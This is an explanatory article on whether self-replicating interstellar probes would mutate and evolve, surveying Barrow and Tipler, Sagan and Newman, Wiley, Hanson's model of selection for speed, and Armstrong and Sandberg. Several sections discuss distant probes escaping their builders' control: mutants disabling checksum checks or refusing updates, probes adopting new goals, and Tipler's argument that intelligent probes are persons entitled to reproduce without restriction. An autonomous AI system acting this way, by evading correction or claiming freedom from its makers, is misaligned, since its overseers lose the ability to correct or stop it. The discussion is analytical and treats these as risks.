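# Mutation and natural selection among self-replicating interstellar probes

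## Self-replicating probes and the conditions for evolution

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that flies to a star, builds working copies of itself from the material it finds there and sends them on to other stars. Many authors call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in the 1940s how a machine could in principle reproduce itself. Nobody has built one. The idea is attractive because whoever launches the first probe pays for only one spacecraft, and the rest are built from material in other solar systems. It is also risky, because probes that copy themselves far from anyone who could inspect them might change from one copy to the next. If their descendants inherited the changes, the population could evolve much as living things do.

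### From arrival to launch

Barrow and Tipler described the cycle in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), and later authors largely follow their description. The probe carries a universal constructor, a machine that can make any device given the materials and instructions, which they assumed would have roughly human intelligence. One engine brakes the probe at the target star. Another, perhaps a solar sail, moves it around the system to look for asteroids, comets and other debris. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, expects this debris to resemble the debris in our solar system because the same chemistry operates everywhere. Metal alloys and silicate rock would provide material for the structure, and carbon-rich asteroids would be used for water and plastics.

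For the building stage, Ellery starts from a factory of about 450 tonnes that Robert Freitas designed on paper in 1980. It has excavators, haulers, chemical processors, a fabrication laboratory, assembly robots and machines to test the results. The factory first grows to full capacity and then builds probes, which leave for the nearest unoccupied stars while the parent stays behind to explore and report. A generation is complete when the new probes arrive.

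The length of a probe generation depends mostly on the engine. Barrow and Tipler put the average distance between stars at five light years. They thought chemical rockets could reach 90 kilometres a second by swinging past Jupiter and the Sun, but at that speed the crossing would take more than 16,000 years. They guessed that the best compromise was a ship travelling at a twentieth of the speed of light and a building period of 100 years, which makes a generation 200 years long. Ellery thinks a few years of building would be enough.

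The number of generations matters more for evolution than their length, because each generation is another chance for copying errors. Ellery calculates that 24 generations would yield about 424 billion probes, enough for every star in the Galaxy, if every probe makes two copies and all of them keep reproducing. But this calculation does not account for where the probes are. A lineage that crossed the Galaxy's 100,000 light years in 24 jumps would have to average over 4,000 light years a jump. Ellery assumes 100-year flights at a tenth of the speed of light, which gives jumps of ten light years, so the crossing would take some 10,000 generations. The figure of 24 therefore does not support Ellery's argument that little evolution could take place.

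### A blueprint that serves twice

Von Neumann wanted to know how complex a machine must be before its descendants can become more complex than it is. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, he answered with a machine that has a constructor, a copier and a description of both (for a probe, the blueprint). The constructor reads the blueprint and builds a new constructor and a new copier. The copier then duplicates the blueprint without following its instructions, and the duplicate goes into the new machine. The copier has to be a separate device because a blueprint cannot contain a complete blueprint of itself.

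A probe's descendants inherit changes to its blueprint. Suppose a cosmic ray alters one instruction so that the blueprint specifies a thinner shield. The constructor builds the thinner shield and the copier duplicates the altered instruction, so the new probe has both the thin shield and the instruction for making it, as will its own copies. Fabrication errors are usually not inherited. If a casting warps and leaves one probe with a weak shield, that probe may fail, but its blueprint is sound and so are any copies it manages to build. The exception is a flaw in the copier, which can introduce new errors into every blueprint it handles.

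Von Neumann also allowed for an additional part that handles all the functions not needed for reproduction. A change to the constructor or the copier will usually end the lineage, but a machine can still reproduce after a change to this additional part and pass the change on to its descendants. He expected new complexity to arise this way. His own design, a pattern of cells on a grid, has the right logic for evolution but hardly evolves in practice, because almost any disturbance makes it fall apart.

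### Three conditions

For a population to evolve by selection, its members must differ, their offspring must inherit the differences, and some variants must leave more offspring than others, or leave them sooner. These conditions are not specific to biology, but a population of machines does not meet them automatically.

Of the conditions for evolution, variation is the one that engineers have tried hardest to remove. Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, thought they would fail. In Physics Today's *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of readers' letters from March 1982, he argued that no template guarantees a faithful copy and that cosmic rays would steadily cause alterations. Three other correspondents, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj, argued that flawless self-repair would take infinite energy. But a fleet of probes can tolerate some errors, as long as the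 rate is low enough for the number of copies it makes. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, points to ordinary computer memory, which leaks charge so fast that the machine must restore every bit many times a second, yet almost never lets an error through unnoticed. Designers could do better still with error-correcting codes, which store extra data so that a machine can find and repair damage. However, today's computers have people to replace their failing parts, and no memory chip has yet had to last through a flight of centuries.

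Inheritance requires each probe to pass on the blueprint it carries, and designers could interrupt this. Wiley suggests that a checksum, a short number computed from a body of data that almost always changes if the data change, might be enough to prevent any mutant from becoming active. But the blueprint also specifies the device that performs the check, so a mutation could disable it. Alternatively, new probes could receive their blueprint by radio from a master copy at home, so that a change in one probe would not be passed on. Barrow and Tipler mention radio delivery for bulky data, such as the instructions for synthesising an egg cell. Sending the whole blueprint this way would involve long waits, and a probe that no longer received the transmissions would escape this control.

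A mutation that shortens the building period, or makes a probe launch five copies where its relatives launch two, will spread for as long as there are free stars within reach. A change in hull colour gives no such advantage. Most mutations will not help a probe reproduce. Ellery expects them to end in abject failure because engineered machines are brittle, and the fragility of von Neumann's pattern supports this. Brittleness makes useful mutations rare but not impossible, and selection works on whatever survives. Barrow and Tipler borrowed a distinction from the ecology of island colonisation, where species reproduce fast in empty territory and more slowly in full territory. They expected probes to follow the same pattern because the builders would program them to. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled what happens when competition among the colonists determines the pace.

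### Why the origin cannot supervise

Distance limits how quickly anyone can correct or switch off a faulty probe, because neither the report of the fault nor the command sent in reply can travel faster than light. If a generation lasts 200 years, a probe 100 light years from home can report a fault and receive a correction just as its first copies reach their own stars. At 1,000 light years, the exchange takes 2,000 years, or ten generations. If each probe makes two copies and there is room for them, the tenth generation alone may number 1,024. At 50,000 light years, the exchange takes 100,000 years, or 500 generations.

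Simulations of probe fleets often ignore this delay. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, gave every probe instant knowledge of where all the others had been and were going, and acknowledged that this was unrealistic. They also assumed that no copy contained a mistake. They used the model to estimate how fast a fleet could explore, but it cannot be used to test whether the fleet would stay uniform.

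The builders would still have some control over distant probes. A radio signal moves twenty times faster than a ship at a twentieth of the speed of light, so it will eventually overtake the expansion. Barrow and Tipler, as well as Ellery, expect builders to send out new designs this way. But an update only repairs a probe that accepts it, and a mutant may have lost that ability. To use force, the builders would have to send a ship. A ship no faster than the probes could gain on them by flying straight on while they stop to build, but it would need 40,000 years, or 200 generations, to catch the leading probes if they were 1,000 light years ahead. Benford proposed keeping the machines within a few hundred parsecs of home. Even then, the builders could be ten generations late, since 300 parsecs is about 1,000 light years.

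### The quarrel over the Fermi paradox

Researchers first raised concerns about mutation in self-replicating probes while debating whether extraterrestrial civilisations exist. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between calculations that some civilisation should have spread through the Galaxy long ago and the lack of any sign that one has. Michael Hart argued in 1975 that other civilisations do not exist. Tipler (1980), in the *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Astronomical Society*, rebuilt Hart's argument around self-replicating probes.

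In their later book, Barrow and Tipler estimate that probes travelling at the speed of chemical rockets would cover the Galaxy in about 300 million years, a small part of its age. If each probe had a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the rate targeted by the British Interplanetary Society's Daedalus starship study, launching three would reduce the chance that all fail to one in a trillion. The three launches would cost about 30 billion dollars, roughly the price of the Apollo programme. The probes would carry on even if their builders died out, so a single civilisation would be enough to fill the Galaxy. Tipler concluded that no such civilisation has ever existed, because its probes are not here.

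Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 with *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. They accepted that such probes would be conspicuous. According to Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight, they assumed much faster replication than Tipler had, so the machines would by now have consumed a large share of the Galaxy's raw material. As Wiley reports it, they feared a mutation that would lead the probes to destroy the home world, or to reproduce without limit and turn the Galaxy's matter into more probes, like a cancer. They argued that we see no probes because a wise civilisation would foresee this danger and never build them.

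Wiley notes that Tipler had already conceded the danger of mutation in his 1980 paper, where he argued that engineers, unlike natural selection, have foresight and can build in restrictions on faulty reproduction. Barrow and Tipler later expanded this into three replies. Builders could integrate the program that controls a probe so closely with the rest of its programming that a copy without it could not reproduce. They could settle colonies of their own kind at each star, where the colonists, more intelligent than the probes, would destroy any that went astray. Or they might not mind losing control, since an intelligent probe would be a person and entitled to its freedom. Barrow and Tipler thought the third was the most likely, and in a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1986 Tipler insisted that nobody may restrict the reproduction of a person made of metal.

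These replies vary in strength. Weaving control into reproduction is a substantive engineering idea. In von Neumann's terms, it moves obedience from the part that can vary to the parts where a change is usually fatal. It guards better against a copy losing the control program entirely, the accident Barrow and Tipler had in mind, than against a slight alteration to the program. The colonies would themselves need to stay loyal for millions of years. Appealing to the rights of machines means conceding the point at issue, that the probes may stop obeying their makers.

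Wiley also compared probe replication with cell division in the human body. Filling the Galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, while a body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never develop a malignant tumour. Nicholson and Forgan objected that a probe is not equivalent to a cell, since it would contain a great many cell-like components and complex software. The objection is fair and greatly weakens Wiley's comparison. Nicholson and Forgan nevertheless agreed that the fear of mutation would not stop every civilisation from building probes.

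Sagan and Newman's position has a serious weakness as an answer to the Fermi paradox, because restraint explains the silence only if every civilization shows it. But this objection does little to show that probes would stay faithful to their original design. Tipler's argument requires only that probes spread, and a mutant that spreads meets that requirement as well as any other probe.

### Blueprints, selection and goals

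Both sides of this debate treat questions with separate answers as if they were one. In a few lines of a letter, Benford goes from imperfect templates to altered motives to a suicidal attack on the home planet. Ellery argues the opposite, starting from good error correction and concluding that no probe will ever prey on others or hunt down intelligent species.

Whether a probe's blueprint changes depends on how it is stored and copied, and an engineer could answer the question with an error rate per generation. Such changes may not lead to evolution. If every altered probe fails to reproduce, mutation only reduces the number of probes that can.

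Whether selection favours a change in the probes depends on how many stars are unoccupied, how much time there is and what competing probes do. Selection can act even without copying errors. If the builders launched two models and one copied itself faster, that model would take a growing share of the stars. Damage can also accumulate without selection favouring it, and the lineage then deteriorates instead of adapting.

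Goal change is separate from mutation, since a mutation may improve a furnace without affecting a probe's goals, and a probe with an intact blueprint may still adopt new goals because of what it has learned. Barrow and Tipler themselves supply the argument for this in criticising the idea that aliens are all hiding from us. They object that people treat an advanced civilisation as one individual with one set of goals, when its members hold different information and will disagree, especially if many light years separate them. Probes of human-level intelligence would be in the same position. Ellery's remedy is to store the control system in a form the probe cannot rewrite, which prevents it from learning. But Ellery also wants the probe to adapt to unfamiliar star systems and grants that this implies a capacity to learn or evolve, so the two aims conflict, and more accurate copying would not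 resolve the conflict.

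## Selection for speed at the edge of an expansion

Even if every copy is perfect, selection can act on differences among the first probes. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Robin Hanson (1998) modelled how colonists compete for unowned stars, the commons of the title, as a wave of settlement spreads. He concluded that, given enough time, the only colonies left at the leading edge would be those that advance at the highest average speed a lineage can sustain.

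Hanson was writing for astronomers who search for alien civilisations. He thought they relied too much on intuition about what such civilisations would want. Some assumed that life fills every niche, while others, including Sagan and Newman, expected only peaceful societies with stable populations to last long enough to spread. A formal model would at least show which conclusions depend on which assumptions. In *Burning Cosmic Commons*, a mailing-list post, Hanson (1999) reported that the journal Icarus had asked for a revised version of the paper, but it remains unpublished.

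### Selection among preferences

The idea that selection can act on what people want came from economics. Economists usually take preferences as given, but Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, let natural selection determine them. In their model, the population grows until the environment can support no more, and in equilibrium everyone has the preferences that leave the most descendants. They follow the "golden rule" of saving, which gives every generation the highest sustainable consumption, and act as if the welfare of later generations counted as much as their own.

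Real people do not behave quite this way. Collins (2013) notes in *Natural selection and saving* that savings rates in rich Western countries are well below the golden rule. The model describes where selection leads if nothing else interferes, and an actual population may be far from that point. Hanson's results call for the same caution because they describe a wave that has already settled into a steady pattern.

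Selection favours patience and saving in Hansson and Stuart's population because it has nowhere left to expand. At the edge of an interstellar expansion, there is always another empty star to colonise, so selection favours different behaviour. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, an essay on why the universe looks dead, cites Hansson and Stuart's work for the claim that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or decide not to replicate will end up outnumbered.

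### What the model assumes

Hanson describes seeds that fly between oases and grow into colonies. For self-replicating probes, a seed is a probe, an oasis is a star system with usable material, and a colony is whatever the probe builds there before its copies leave.

The model requires colonies to differ in their preferences, or at least to be able to change them. The sociologist William Bainbridge had already simulated one source of variety in *Computer simulation of cultural drift* (1984). He allowed a colony's culture to change at random in matters of little practical value to its members. The simulated civilisations grew into irregular shapes, left habitable worlds near home unsettled and expanded more slowly than models without drift had predicted.

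Hanson cites Bainbridge's simulation as evidence that selection effects appear even over fairly short interstellar distances. Random change makes some colonies lose interest in expanding, which slows the whole civilisation. Selection can still occur, because the colonies that stay interested found most of the new ones. Gilster (2005), in *On Expansion into the Galaxy*, quotes a paper on the Fermi paradox by the physicist Claudius Gros, who dropped the assumption that colonies automatically inherit all their founders' characteristics. If a fast colony's daughters were no faster than other colonies, its lineage would lose its advantage after one jump. Hanson's argument therefore requires colonies to change enough to produce fast lineages while still inheriting speed reliably.

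In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković doubts that advanced societies would want to expand. He argues that the urge to fill territory is a product of natural selection, and that societies of machines or uploaded minds will no longer be subject to it. He expects them to stay compact, like city-states, and make better use of the resources they have, because distance slows communication and makes computation less efficient. He may be right about most civilisations, but to defeat Hanson's argument he would have to be right about almost every colony, since a few that keep moving are enough to form a leading edge. His argument is also weaker for self-replicating probes, because their designers built them to spread.

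Hanson also assumes that colonies are autonomous and that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty system, so whoever lands first keeps it. He thought a claim would be especially hard to enforce against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a reply to the computer engineer Wei Dai, he also gave a practical reason, which was that selection alone predicts how colonists behave when there are no property rights. If ownership could change their behaviour, a modeller would have to know what they value.

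Technology stays fixed in the model. Hanson (2000) defended this assumption in another mailing-list discussion, *Re: predictions if wave passed here*. He argued that even at current rates of progress, engineers should come close to the physical limits within a thousand years, which is brief compared with an expansion across the cosmos. The model would also work if inventors near the centre broadcast each advance to all the colonies at the speed of light.

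The last main assumption is that the expansion has gone on long enough for selection to take effect. Hanson does not say how many generations that takes. For simplicity, he also assumes that all systems offer the same resources, the space between them is uniform, probes jump much farther than the distance between neighbouring stars, and a probe that reaches an occupied system is too weak to go on to another.

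### Growth per generation

A probe lands and its colony grows for s years. The colony then launches copies, which fly x light years at speed v. One generation therefore lasts

T = s + x/v,

where the stay s includes the time the probe needs to stop on arrival. By the time of the launch the colony has gathered resources R, after paying for the launch site. Each probe costs C. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy some probes in flight, so A probes must leave for one to arrive on average. The colony launches R/C probes, and the number that arrive is

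G = R(T − x/v) / (C A).

The expression in brackets is the generation time minus the flight time, which is the length of the stay on the ground. A longer stay raises R, and a longer jump raises A. Faster or tougher probes take more resources to build, which raises C, though toughness also lowers A.

At the leading edge almost every star is free, so each arriving probe can found a colony, and G is the average number of successors a colony leaves. The front moves x light years in T years. Hanson's edge condition is to choose the jump, the generation time, the speed and the toughness of the probes so as to

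maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

Without the constraint, the best plan would be to leave at once with very few probes. A lineage that did this would have a G below 1, so it would shrink with every jump until it died out.

Selection also lowers G, the average number of successors per colony, when it is above 1. Suppose colonies at the front leave two successors each. A colony that launched slightly earlier, or sent its probes slightly farther, could still leave more than one successor. Its descendants would pull ahead of their relatives and multiply in empty territory until they formed a new front. Some of their own descendants could then do the same. This continues until G is exactly 1, when any further gain in speed would make the lineage shrink. At a front that no variant can overtake, each colony therefore launches a great many probes, of which on average only one survives to found the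 next colony.

The argument applies whatever motive the lineage at the front started with, even if nobody wanted speed for its own sake, as long as the lineage's behaviour meets the condition and its descendants inherit that behaviour.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Hanson gives no values for growth, costs or losses, and in the 2000 discussion he was still asking engineers for rough estimates. The numbers below are invented to show how the condition works.

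Let a colony's resources grow as the tenth power of its age, R = (s/100 years)^10. Each probe takes one unit of resources to build, C = 1, so the colony has enough for one probe after 100 years and 1,024 after 200. Losses grow exponentially with distance, A = e^(x/10 light years), so 37% of probes survive each ten light years of travel. Every probe flies at half the speed of light, v = 0.5c.

Setting G equal to 1 gives x = 100 ln(s/100), where x is the jump in light years and s is the stay in years. Each light year of flight takes two years regardless of how long the colony stays, so the front moves fastest when x/s is largest. This ratio peaks at ln(s/100) = 1, which gives a stay of 100e, or 272 years, and a jump of 100 light years. A colony launches about 22,000 probes, of which one arrives. A generation lasts 472 years and the front moves at 0.212c, less than half the speed of the probes,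 because the lineage spends more than half its time building.

Some other strategies under the same assumptions show why this one wins:

| Stay at each star | Jump | Probes launched | Successors per colony | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 years | 100 light years | 9,537 | 0.43 | 0.222c |
| 272 years | 100 light years | 22,026 | 1 | 0.212c |
| 350 years | 100 light years | 275,855 | 12.5 | 0.182c |
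| 165 years | 50 light years | 148 | 1 | 0.189c |
| 739 years | 200 light years | 485 million | 1 | 0.176c |

The lineage that stays 350 years multiplies more than twelvefold in each generation, and it would be the most successful one in a region with many free stars and no rivals. But a mutant that leaves ten years earlier still has about nine successors per colony and reaches each new star ten years sooner. Further mutations can keep shortening the stay until it reaches 272 years. A lineage that stays only 250 years moves even faster but cannot last. After ten jumps, it would have an average of one descendant colony for every 4,300 colonies it started with.

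Now suppose that a lineage uses half of its output for something other than probes, such as research or monuments. Its best jump is still 100 light years, but it has to stay 291 years at each star to launch the same 22,000 probes, so it expands at 0.204c. The delay at each star is small because a colony at this age doubles its output in about 20 years, but the delays add up to 195 years after 1,000 light years and 1,950 years, or about four generations, after 10,000 light years. By then the faster lineage will have claimed the stars at the edge.

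Many lineages would also disappear from such a front by chance, including some with useful mutations. If probes fail independently and colonies leave an average of one successor each, about 37% of colonies leave none, 37% leave one and 26% leave more.

### What the edge rewards

Selection at the edge very strongly favors probes that can survive the flight. If the losses per light year are constant, halving them reduces A to its square root. In the illustration, probes twice as tough would need only 148 launches for one arrival instead of 22,000, so a lineage could put up to 148 times the resources into each probe. By the same arithmetic, Hanson reckons that a trillion ordinary probes are equivalent to a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough.

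Hanson also derives how much extra cost a lineage should accept for greater toughness. According to the paper's text, a 1% gain in toughness at the best design is worth a percentage rise in cost at least as large as A. This looks like a slip, because the paper's equation gives the logarithm of A instead. In the illustration, A is 22,000 and its logarithm is 10, so a 1% gain in toughness is worth a cost increase of about 10%, which is still large.

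The best time to leave depends on how a colony's growth rate changes. In the illustration, a colony grows by 10% a year at age 100 and by 3.7% a year at age 272, when it launches. Leaving makes sense then because the growth rate has fallen. If the rates of growth and loss were both constant, a colony could double both its stay and its jump without changing the front's speed. If the growth rate were rising, it would always be better to wait.

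Hanson concludes from this that if the earliest colonists behave roughly as edge colonists do, they should not leave the Solar System in large numbers until technological progress and economic growth, which has sped up over the course of history, begin to slow. Ships that leave before then use resources that would have brought a better return at home.

Hanson expects the expansion to settle, far from its origin, into a travelling wave, which keeps its shape as it moves. Colonists in such a wave would be impatient about falling behind but otherwise extremely patient. They would accept an investment that took thousands of years to pay off, as long as the returns arrived wherever the front was by then. *Evolved Preferences* (Hanson 1997) describes a similar result about markets. In a model by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, selection among investors who reproduce asexually favours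 the greatest possible patience, some caution about risk and the most accurate beliefs.

Selection at the edge could also remove abilities that probes have no use for there. In the 2000 discussion, a critic, David Blenkinsop, asked whether Hanson was imagining settlers so uniform that none could conceive of settling down. Hanson replied that the leading edge is a very stable and "dumb" environment, where a probe has to deal with little besides the varying density of dead matter in its path. Large probes might carry spare abilities with few extra resources, but in small ones selection might remove resource-intensive features such as sexual reproduction or a memory of human desires. The outcome depends on how much each feature adds to the resources a probe needs. A few extra grams of stored data would hardly affect a heavy ship's speed, so the data would be more likely to disappear through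 random loss than through selection.

### Behind the edge

Colonies launch at different times and stars are not ideally spaced, so some lineages will land late even if they follow the best strategy, and they will find some of the stars already taken. Hanson uses Q for the chance that a probe lands at a free system. Q is close to 1 at the edge and falls farther back. A colony that delivers G probes to the next region leaves G × Q successors there.

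To predict how late colonists behave, Hanson assumes that they keep the preferences that selection gave their ancestors at the edge. The value U of landing at a certain place and time is then

U(now) = maximum of G × Q × U(next generation),

so a colonist wants many successors and wants them in good positions. Hanson solves this for colonists who do not mind risk. He argues that this is reasonable because widely separated copies of the same strategy spread the risk among themselves. Small random variations in where and when probes land make little difference to the results.

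Later generations stay longer at each star. Their probes are less likely to find a free system, so each colony has to deliver more of them than its parent did, which takes more resources. If toughness is fixed, the colonies also send their probes at lower speeds, which reduces losses towards the end of the flight. The advantage of being near the edge shrinks with each generation. The lineages grow in number but fall farther behind the edge.

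Late colonists cannot catch up, since the front is already moving at the highest speed a lineage can sustain when every star is free. To gain on it, they would have to leave earlier with fewer probes, some of which would find their targets taken, so their lineage would shrink. Hanson derives a formula for a simple case in which probe speed and toughness are fixed and the relevant rates change linearly. If each generation loses a distance d relative to the front, the chance of finding a star free is Q = e^(−d²/2K), where K depends on how quickly growth slows and flight losses mount. The less likely a lineage is to find free stars, the more ground it loses with each generation.

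Crowding also leads colonists to begin landing at poorer types of system and to devote more resources to finding out which systems are still free. Probes that leave the same region at the same time still have the same speed, toughness and destination region, even if they come from different types of system. They always fly faster than the front advances, because the front's average speed includes the time spent at stops.

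In Hanson's model, almost all the probes at a system leave together once growth there has fallen to a cutoff rate. A small remnant may stay behind, but if the departure has slowed its growth further, it will leave as soon as it can rather than settle and build a civilisation.

This explains why some resources would go unused. In the illustration the cutoff is 3.7% a year, so a colony at the edge would ignore any project with a lower return. Enclosing a star to capture its light, or extracting a large part of its mass, might well be too slow. Hanson wrote in 1999 that colonies use up the resources that let them grow quickly. If comets were better than asteroids for fast growth, a wave would leave behind systems with many asteroids and few comets.

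Hanson also shows that some systems will never receive a probe, and suggests that ours might be one of them. No system has the resources to launch an unlimited number of probes. When free stars become too rare, even the colony with the most resources can no longer expect to leave a successor, so some stars are never reached, though perhaps very few. If the system with the most resources could launch a million probes, the proof would establish only that about one system in a million stays untouched. More might escape in practice, but the proof is not evidence that they will.

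The invented numbers above cannot be used to calculate what happens behind the edge, because they keep the losses per light year constant. Hanson found that with constant losses, risk-neutral colonists would always rather fly on than land among rivals, so no probe would ever land. He calls this result nonsensical. The travelling wave is possible only if the danger per light year increases during the flight.

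### Slower waves

Many readers doubted that the interior would be quiet. Hal Finney suggested in 1999 that a second wave might specialise in whatever the first had left. In the 2000 discussion, Eugene Leitl objected that pioneers stay and adapt, and that successors follow them as forests follow weeds. Hanson largely accepted this. He said in 1999 that there might be a third and a fourth wave as well, and in 2000 that life probably does fill every niche eventually, though how long that would take remained an open question.

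The paper gives a rule for when a second wave can be ignored. Suppose two waves start from the same place and the first meets no wave from elsewhere. The volume each has covered grows with the cube of its speed. Since 0.79 cubed is just under one half, a second wave moving at less than 79% of the first wave's speed will have covered less than half of the first wave's volume. Most of the settled region would then look as the model predicts. In a thin disc like the Galaxy's, a large wave can spread only sideways, so area matters instead of volume and the threshold falls to 71%.

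The lineage that spends half its output on other goals fails this test by a wide margin. It moves at 96% of the front's speed, so its sphere would contain 89% of the front's volume, and it would reach most places long before they could count as abandoned. Selection has kept it away from the leading edge without eliminating it. If the first wave moves on and leaves most resources behind, the slower lineage could eventually hold nearly all of them.

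Slower waves could also start from mutations, and the paper mentions large changes of preference among first-wave colonists as one possible source. The 79% rule does not apply to these waves, because it covers only waves with a common origin. A colony 10,000 light years from home whose members lose the urge to move on could spread in every direction through the territory around it, with no distance to make up. Even a very slow wave could fill its own neighbourhood this way, and many such colonies could together fill the whole interior.

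How quiet the interior stays therefore depends on how often settlers appear among the descendants of pioneers. Hanson recognised in 2000 that variation among the original colonists is enough to produce a fast front, but that the fast colonists must then vary enough to produce some that stop. He guessed that slower waves from the original source would be more important than changes in the "genome" of colonists at the edge. He did not estimate how much slower these waves would be, because that again required the missing figures for growth, cost and losses.

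The model needs preferences to vary enough for selection to find the fastest strategy, but its account of the interior assumes that colonists who fall behind keep their old preferences. Both could be true if small changes are common and large ones rare. A series of small changes can shorten a stay from 350 years to 272, whereas turning a pioneer into a settler may take one large change. But late colonists are no longer under the conditions that made selection favor speed, so small changes toward longer stays could also accumulate.

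### What astronomers might find

If a wave had passed through our part of the Galaxy, the model would explain several observations that puzzle astronomers. Vast clouds of gas and dust remain unused, and a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light. Hanson's colonists would have left such slow-growing resources alone and had no reason to send us signals.

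The model also makes predictions that astronomers could check. There should be a wall of colonisation activity at some distance, possibly a very great one. Nearby resources that support fast growth should be scarcer than expected from natural processes. Abandoned mines and launchers might remain, along with debris from failed probes. When announcing the paper, Hanson wrote of large numbers of used-up oases and crashed seeds. These predictions don't make a past wave likely, and Hanson says that nothing in the sky is puzzling if expanding civilisations are extremely rare.

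His later work does not rely on the quiet interior. In his 1998 essay on the Great Filter, he expects an expansion to use nearly all the matter it can economically reach, including backwaters like the Solar System, and expects neighbours to return if a colony fails. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model civilisations that visibly change the regions they control and stay there unless another such civilisation displaces them. They assume that these civilisations all expand at the same speed and infer from the empty sky that it must be high, without deriving it from competition among colonies.

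### What Hanson left unmodelled

The paper says its most serious omission may be slower waves. It also leaves out dangers that strike a whole region at once, such as a gamma-ray burst or a collision with another civilisation's wave. Spreading risk over many probes gives no protection against these if all the probes are in the same region. In reality, gas, dust and stars are clumped, so a probe suited to one part of the Galaxy might do badly in another.

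The paper also does not model how selection would change the preferences of colonists who have fallen behind, although it lists this as a subject for future research. This is a large gap for the evolution of probes, because most of the settled volume lies behind the edge. Most probes would therefore be in regions where the model carries over their ancestors' values unchanged.

The model also leaves out coordination among colonies. Hanson (2008) argues in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that what sort of colonists our descendants will be depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can predict so much from selection because living things coordinate only locally. If the builders of the first probes could bind all later generations to an agreement, the edge condition would no longer determine what happens.

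The number of generations is also uncertain. With jumps of 100 light years, as in the illustration, a lineage crosses the Galaxy in about 1,000 generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's short jumps give evolutionary pressure many generations to act, while very long jumps would give it few.

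## Jump length, speed limits and the cost of other goals

A lineage covering 50,000 light years, half the width of the Galaxy, needs 10,000 generations if it jumps five light years at a time and 500 if it jumps 100. If builders can launch probes directly at distant stars, one or two generations are enough.

### Counting generations

Suppose each generation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an inherited change of any kind. The chance that a lineage is unchanged after n generations is then 0.9999^n, or about 37% for 10,000 generations, 95% for 500 and 99.98% for two.

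If 100 billion probes settle the Galaxy in two generations, about 20 million of them will carry a mutation on average. But few free stars remain by the time they arrive, so even a mutation that makes a probe faster gives it little advantage. If settlement takes 500 generations instead, a mutation in the tenth has 490 more in which to spread. Small improvements can also build on one another over 500 generations, which is almost impossible in two.

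These percentages hold only if the chance of change is the same for every generation, however long the flight. If changes come from damage in flight, that chance depends on distance instead. If it is 1 in 10,000 for every five light years, 37% of lineages arrive unchanged, whether they stop 10,000 times or not at all. Direct flight would still limit selection, because probes do not reproduce on the way.

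Long jumps reduce the number of generations, which prevents lineages from evolving greater speed over time, but they do not remove differences among the first probes, so those designs still compete. A model that flies 1% faster than another arrives about 1% sooner at every star, with or without stops. Over 50,000 light years at half the speed of light, that is a lead of about 1,000 years.

Competition also affects jump length. In the worked example of Hanson's model, the best jump is always ten times the distance over which the share of surviving probes falls to 37%. That distance was ten light years, so the best jump was 100 light years. If it were 5,000 light years, the best plan would be a single jump of 50,000 light years, and the front would move at almost the full speed of the probes. Selection for speed therefore favours long jumps wherever flight is safe, which leaves fewer generations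 for further selection.

### Launching directly at other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), the Oxford researchers Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how a civilisation could send probes from a single solar system directly to every galaxy within reach. They wanted to show that the Fermi paradox applies to millions of galaxies, not only ours. Their scheme is the main alternative to Hanson's picture of a front that advances in short hops.

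Machines would first take Mercury apart and turn about half of it into a swarm of mirrors around the Sun. The first mirrors would power the mining of material for more, so the work would speed up, taking about 31 years in total. The swarm would then power fixed launchers, such as magnetic guns or lasers, so a probe would have to carry only the fuel to brake at its destination.

The payload, the part that builds copies, weighs 30 grams in their main design. They arrived at this figure by comparison with nature, where an acorn weighing a gram can build an oak, and they also calculated everything for a payload of 500 tonnes, their figure for the self-copying part of Freitas's 1980 design, without its rockets. Their results for three kinds of braking rocket are as follows:

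| Braking rocket | Speed | Launch mass, 30 g payload | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy, 30 g payload | Time, 500 t payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

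Each arriving probe would build another swarm and almost simultaneously launch probes at all the stars in its galaxy. Nearly every star within reach would receive a probe after two or three generations.

Armstrong and Sandberg cite this small number of generations as an objection to Hanson, whose colonists need many generations to evolve their wasteful haste. They add that the builders could control such an expansion more easily, and that a single civilisation could plausibly keep the same motives in all its colonies. They also conclude that there would be no tendency to waste resources, but this does not follow, because rival builders could still choose to be wasteful from the first launch even though a small number of generations prevents waste from evolving.

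The scheme is most vulnerable to dust. The number of probes needed for one arrival grows exponentially with distance, as in the worked example for Hanson's model. It equals e^(dAρ), where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous particles. Armstrong and Sandberg use a very low density. For the farthest galaxies, they calculate that 31 probes are needed at 0.99c and round this up to 40. At ten times that density, the same formula gives about 740 trillion probes per galaxy. They acknowledge that such a density would make it hard to leave our local group of galaxies.

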